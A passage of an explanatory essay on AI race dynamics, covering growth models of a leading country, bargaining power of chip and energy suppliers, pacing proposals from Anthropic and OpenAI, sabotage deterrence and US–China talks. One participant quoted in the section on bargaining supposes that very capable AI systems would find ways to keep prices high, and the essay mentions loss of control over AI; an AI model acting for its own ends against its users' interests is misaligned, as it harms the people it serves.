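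Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with a self-feeding gap, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it started early and much less often if it started later. It fits the other runs less well, because switching from weak to strong denial in those runs raised the success rate from 30% to 93% even at a fivefold gap, and strong denial worked about equally well at several early starting points.

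The test also assumes that a follower can deny the leader hardware. China has little power to do that to the United States today. Some other countries have more, because the United States depends on their machines and chips.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that AI can replace human labor completely. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix and finds that deployment then adds less to income while AI is a small part of the workforce. The difference disappears as AI comes to dominate the workforce, if the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labor is above 1. Below 1, the shortage of people limits output however much AI the leader deploys, as in the earlier example of partly automated research. Deployment could then add only a limited amount to the income gap, so a 100-fold gap would have to come mostly from better technology.

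Drawing all values in a range with equal probability gives extreme values the same weight as ordinary ones. Learning from use, for example, varies between 0 and 1. At 1, a leader that used twice as much AI as the follower would double its technological advantage every year from that experience alone. Sytsma chose such wide ranges because there is no data on these effects, and describes the results as patterns rather than forecasts. The share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap is therefore not the probability of such a gap.

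The values also stay constant within each run. With λx at 0.5 and no other effects, a leader with a 10% advantage in technology would have a 1.4-million-fold advantage after ten years. Long before that, software would probably approach its limits and the feedback would weaken. Sytsma notes that if followers also caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would become very large but finite instead of growing endlessly. A gap that stops growing can close again once the leader slows down, so the lead would not necessarily be permanent.

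The model leaves out third countries, alliances, trade between the blocs, and any loss of control over AI. It may therefore be a better description of feedback between two closed economies than of a world in which most countries buy AI from abroad.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson adds the missing countries. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two countries with the same growth rate keep the same relative size. If AI and robots could do all work, a country could turn output into more labor and labor into more output, and growth might speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with

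Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so the bigger country grows faster. If it starts out twice as large as its rival, it is three times as large by the time it has doubled and five times as large by the time it has quadrupled. The two-developer model gives the same curve when the returns parameter r is 2. Davidson mentions that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

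Trade between other countries is the first obstacle to a permanent lead. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other countries, trading with each other, would form an economy three times as large and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would take the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

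No country can make everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Davidson doesn't consider this a strong objection. If economies were doubling every year or faster, a leader could make up the loss quickly, or it could reduce its trade gradually instead.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its own companies from selling their most profitable services and machines abroad. This would sacrifice income now for a larger share of world income later, and many citizens would object. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Belonging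 to such a bloc would then matter more to a country without a leading developer than doing its own AI research.

Even a lead of this kind would end when technology reached its limits and the others caught up, unless the leader had already taken resources that nobody else could get. Davidson's example is solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of this energy could keep its share after its technological advantage was gone. The example depends on technology that doesn't exist yet and on other countries not using force to prevent the claim.

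Economic size also doesn't give a country control over others. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. A reply argues that a large enough technological lead might eventually let a country disable an opponent's nuclear forces. Nuclear deterrence would protect few other countries in any case, since most have no nuclear weapons.

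### Catching up with someone else's AI

Davidson expects much of the new industry to develop outside the leading country. AI would supply abundant cognitive labor, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, which would then build the new robots in Germany.

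In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo objects that copying takes people months or years. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as today, anything German engineers copy will already be obsolete. Davidson replies that the Germans would have AI as well. Kokotajlo answers that AI from a developer six months behind would be far too slow, at least if progress is as fast as in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. Davidson largely accepts this for the period of fastest progress, when a six-month lead might be worth as much as having a thousand times as many researchers. But software gains eventually run out. Followers could then develop or rent AI about as good as the leader's, and Germany could catch up if building up factories and robots would still take years.

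The answer depends on how often the leader can double its industry before that happens. Suppose the leading country has 25% of the world's factories and machines, the other countries have the rest, and only the leader's industry grows during six months of exclusive access to the best AI:

| Time for the leader's industry to double | Leader's share after six months |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 32% |
| 3 months | 57% |
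| 1 month | 96% |

The leader passes half of the world's industry if its own industry doubles in less than about 3.8 months. A country that starts with 1% would need a doubling time of under a month. Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches people at all work, which would leave the rest of the world well ahead. He later accepted that the better AI available at the end of the software gains could shorten it. Kokotajlo expects industry to grow much faster and the software and industrial phases to overlap, so that the leader has more than half before anyone catches up. Both views rest mostly on judgment, because no economy has ever doubled its factories in a few months.

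Renting AI also depends on a company being willing to rent it out, and a company with a monopoly would have good reason to stop German customers from using its AI to copy the company's inventions. If several companies had equally good AI and sold it freely, German manufacturers could use it on the same terms as American ones. In that case, Davidson sees no reason for the gains to stay in the United States unless the government restricts trade.

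Governments may cut off access to AI models, as the United States briefly did in June 2026 with Anthropic's two best models. Competition between American companies would help little if one order covered them all. A country is more secure if it can turn to suppliers under different governments. Open-weight models are one alternative, because nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. However, a country needs enough chips to run it.

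### What third countries have to bargain with

Countries without a leading developer have more to offer if AI progress comes to depend on physical things. Forethought distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development, each with a different delay:

| What AI improves | Main delay | Countries likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a model | United States |
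| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new factories | Also China, the Gulf states and many others |

Forethought roughly estimates a 50% chance that progress would keep accelerating through software alone, 75% if chip technology also improves, and 90% if chip production does too. If software gains taper off, progress could still accelerate later through chip technology and production, but that would require the involvement of more countries.

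Chip-making equipment is probably the strongest asset, because it is the hardest to replace. In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson imagines an AI company that needs the Dutch company ASML to build better chip-printing machines. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, and if the AI company refused, ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-placed developer. Kokotajlo replies that the AI company could buy ASML, hire away its staff, steal its data or go straight to its suppliers. Davidson doubts this would be quick, because much of the knowledge is in people's heads or on computers with no internet connection, and ASML built its factories with many years of its suppliers' output.

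ASML's position is therefore strong as long as a second AI developer would catch up before the leader could replace ASML. It weakens if the leader gets years ahead or sabotages its rivals. The Dutch government would also have to be willing to block a sale of the company, since the owners might profit from a takeover that ended the country's influence.

Ordinary factories give a country less bargaining power because many countries have them, and an AI company that dislikes one country's terms can go to another. But a government can tax what companies produce on its territory, whoever owns the machines. Davidson adds that manufacturers might capture most of the gains if several AI companies compete for their business. Another participant doubts this, arguing that there will be few such companies and that very capable AI systems would find ways to keep prices high.

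Energy gives a country influence if it can build power plants and data centers faster than others. Forethought names Saudi Arabia as willing and able to expand its industry quickly. The American power grid is expanding slowly, which gives AI companies a reason to build elsewhere. The host country controls the land and the power supply, but it still needs American permission to import the best chips, which limits its bargaining power.

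Sytsma's test of containment is a rough measure of what market access is worth. Even the strong version prevented a 100-fold gap in only about a fifth of the runs without self-improving AI and almost none of the runs with it. But the test starts late, when the leader already has five times the follower's income. AI companies currently need sales to pay for chips, so losing a large market such as the European Union would hurt them more now than after AI had made them rich. A country could use that leverage to ask for guaranteed access to later models or for data centers on its soil. Data centers would be safer, because a company can break a promise of access more easily than it can remove a data center.

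## What happens to a lead if the leader slows down?

A leader that slows down gives up part of its lead, and how much depends on whether its followers can keep up their speed without it. This became a practical question in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI, or automated AI research, advances. At today's gaps, the leading country could slow down for some months without losing its lead. To slow down for a year or more and stay ahead, it would need a larger lead or an agreement with its rivals.

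### The arithmetic of spending a lead

In the earlier example, a leader working at twice the old pace was 16 months of progress ahead of a follower that copied it after eight months. If the leader stops improving its models and puts everyone to work on safety, a follower at the old pace catches up in 16 months, and a follower at twice that pace catches up in eight. A speed-up that reaches both developers therefore halves the time the leader has for safety work before a given gap closes.

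If the leader only slows down, the gap closes at the difference between the two paces:

catch-up time = gap / (follower's pace − leader's pace)

If the leader returns to the old pace while the follower stays at double pace, the follower catches up in 16 / (2 − 1) = 16 months. If both return to the old pace, the gap stays at 16 months of old-pace progress, but the calendar lag eventually doubles from 8 months to 16 because the follower needs twice as long to make the same progress.

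### Followers that depend on the leader

The discussion so far has assumed that the follower's pace doesn't depend on what the leader does. But a follower that only copies would catch up eight months after the leader stopped and then have nothing left to copy. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other developers' models, reportedly in part because distillation can close a gap but makes it hard to get ahead.

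Copying would probably contribute less and less even before the follower drew level, as it ran out of useful things to learn. Suppose the follower's own research continues at a constant pace, while the progress it gets from copying shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the leader stops, the follower draws level after

T = G / (s × p) × ln(1 / (1 − s))

where G is the gap, p is the follower's pace when the leader stops, and s is the share of that pace that comes from copying. With a gap of 16, a pace of 2 and half of it from copying, T is 11 months instead of 8. If three quarters comes from copying, T is 15 months.

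| Leader | Follower | Gap after 8 months | Follower draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Old pace | 8 | 16 months |
| Stops | Double pace | 0 | 8 months |
| Stops | Double pace at first, half from copying | 3.4 | 11 months |
| Returns to old pace | Double pace | 8 | 16 months |
| Returns to old pace | Double pace at first, half from copying | 9.7 | Never quite |
| Returns to old pace | Returns to old pace | 16 | Never |

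In the fifth row, the follower's own research is only as fast as the slowed leader's. Copying keeps shrinking the gap but can't close it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies this idea to the US and China. It calls the follower's advantage "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind someone else. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't draft. This builds on IFP's estimate that the leading American labs' 16-fold advantage in compute should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes half of that gap. The evidence on distillation is thin, and ChinaTalk's allowance for other kinds of drafting is a guess.

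ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that capability rises with each multiplication of compute, so giving up a large share of compute sets a developer back less than one might expect. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, halving a developer's compute sets it back a little over two months. With the slower estimate of algorithmic progress, the setback is about three and a half months. Both figures are too low if the developer also has to cut its experiments, because its methods would then improve more slowly.

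Some early evidence suggests that followers slow down when they have less to copy. Zhipu missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One anonymous person familiar with the matter, cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, but new limits on renting chips abroad arrived at the same time. Kyle Chan said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training and intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing affect the large training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, a Chinese developer with enough chips could still build its next flagship while the American leaders paused.

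If a leader stops training, rivals can still learn from the models it already sells. The slowdown reduces copying only once rivals have learned most of what they can from those models.

### The letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter proposed no particular limit, so it wouldn't change anyone's position by itself. IFP makes a more specific suggestion, that companies move chips and staff from automated research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely if that research crosses a risk threshold. A leader with many customers could then earn money from the chips it moved, while a follower still below the threshold could continue its research and catch up.

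In September, Anthropic's chief executive published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordinated limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with China. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting Chinese projects pull ahead. A year or two is more than most estimates of the current lead, so the plan depends on widening the lead or on getting China to slow down too.

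Amodei wants American companies to slow down without losing their lead over China. If all the American companies slowed equally, their order would stay the same, while tighter chip controls and measures against distillation would set Chinese developers back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's *Global Times*, which called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

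On November 30, Amodei followed up with principles for a US law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work. How much progress the company would lose by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If the model would raise the company's pace from 2 to 2.4 times the old pace, a three-month wait would lose 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 months of progress, measured at the old pace. If it would raise the pace from 2 to 4 times, the same wait would lose 6 months. The rule would therefore slow a company only a little at today's rate of improvement, but a lot in the runaway case it is meant to prevent.

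The company with the most capable new model would bear most of that burden. Rivals would gain on it if their models fell below the threshold or if they were outside American law. The law would exempt smaller companies, which should help them catch up, at least at first. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, expects the opposite. He argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams lets incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. His objection is stronger for a small company that reaches the frontier and then has to comply.

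Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable models, and it delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If research moved at twice the old pace, a company that halted it completely for six weeks would lose almost three months of progress at the old pace. But Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued other research, so it probably lost much less. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

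Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company had already told investors in October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month. The post takes the delay to be real because a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk. The same filing warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

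### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each limit. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Shared limits would reduce the disadvantage of pausing because rivals would have to stop at the same point.

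Slowing everyone to the same pace leaves the gap unchanged, but making everyone stop at the same level of capability shrinks it, because the leader gets there first and waits while the others approach. In the example with a gap of 16 months and a follower at double pace, the follower would make 10 months of progress during a five-month wait, leaving a gap of 6. Followers would therefore gain more from OpenAI's proposal than from an equal speed limit, unless the leader could prove its safeguards quickly. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

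OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity (equivalently, pretraining loss), together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He expects further transformative abilities once the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. A model with a loss of about 0.76 had already begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied that pretraining loss is too narrow a measure, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

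| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Such a limit would favor companies that are strong in reinforcement learning over those that rely on better pretraining. It would also favor developers that distill a stronger model in post-training, since this improves their model without lowering the base model's loss. OpenAI's pretraining has improved very quickly in 2026, so its proposal could well restrict OpenAI early. Pachocki had already conceded Kaplan's main point and warned that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

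Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests on finished models, outside auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. A limit based on the ECI would affect Anthropic and OpenAI first, because their models top that index. If it held them back, Google and the Chinese developers would have time to catch up. Anthropic's criticism of OpenAI's yardstick is therefore more than an attempt to protect its own position, though the effect of any limit would depend on its level.

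### Does a larger lead make caution easier?

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a large American lead would provide a safety margin, because a country two years ahead could spend several months on extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. A lead of two months would leave almost no time for it. IFP wants to extend the American lead for a similar reason, and to give the United States more leverage over China. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible.

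*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. An equal speed limit would preserve the American lead, while a limit on capability would let China catch up, so China has less reason to accept the speed limit.

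It's also unclear how large a lead would need to be before the leader could slow down. Qian asked people in Washington this about the United States, and nobody had a clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes former White House AI czar David Sacks saying that the lead is only six to nine months and "every month counts". By that reasoning, a country would never give up any of its lead to slow down, however large the lead became.

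The opposing view is that trying to stay ahead speeds up the race. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though it gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade if those practices are still inadequate, particularly since a company in second place can also set an example. If the leader's research speeds up its followers, then even before slowing down, the leader loses some of the time it hopes to gain for safety.

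### Sabotage and retaliation

A rival that expects to fall too far behind to catch up can try to slow the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would act to stop any one country's bid for AI dominance. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and might eventually attack data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter such bids, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attacks. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction".

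Sabotage would also shrink the leader's lead without making its models any safer. If an attack ruined a three-month training run and stopped other research, a leader working at twice the old pace would lose what used to be six months of progress. A larger lead lets the leader stay ahead after such a loss, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. A missile launch is easy to see, while a data center that trains a model's successor looks much like one that answers customers' questions. A rival might attack too early because it overestimated the leader, or too late because it noticed nothing. The leader could also strengthen its security or spread its work over more sites. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that a growing lead would provoke rivals is stronger than their argument that the threat of sabotage would keep the situation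 stable.

China has milder ways to retaliate. It could restrict exports of rare earths, and many components in American data centers come from China, as Kyle Chan points out in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Such retaliation would reduce the benefit of policies meant to hold China back, especially if it delayed American data centers.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a game-theoretic model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Each side's choice depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether there is a prize to win. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. Fewer chips would still slow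 the sprint, which could be enough for a leader that needs only a few more months.

### What the US–China talks settled

The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping produced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

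The two governments announced no limit on capability or on the pace of research, and no way to verify such a limit. Without verification, either side could gain by cheating. If both agreed to return to the old pace but the follower secretly stayed at double pace, within a year it would make up 12 of the 16 months of progress separating them. If the leader cheated instead, it would add 12 months to the gap.

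IFP thinks the United States could already enforce limits on its own companies through the courts, but reliable limits between countries would currently require large-scale inspections or closing data centers. Less intrusive methods are at an early stage. Inspectors could measure a data center's power use to infer what kind of work it is doing, or rerun a small sample of its computations to check that they match what its owner declared. By one optimistic count that IFP cites, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. IFP wants the two governments to use their new dialogue to prepare these methods and joint guidelines for a sudden rise in AI capabilities.
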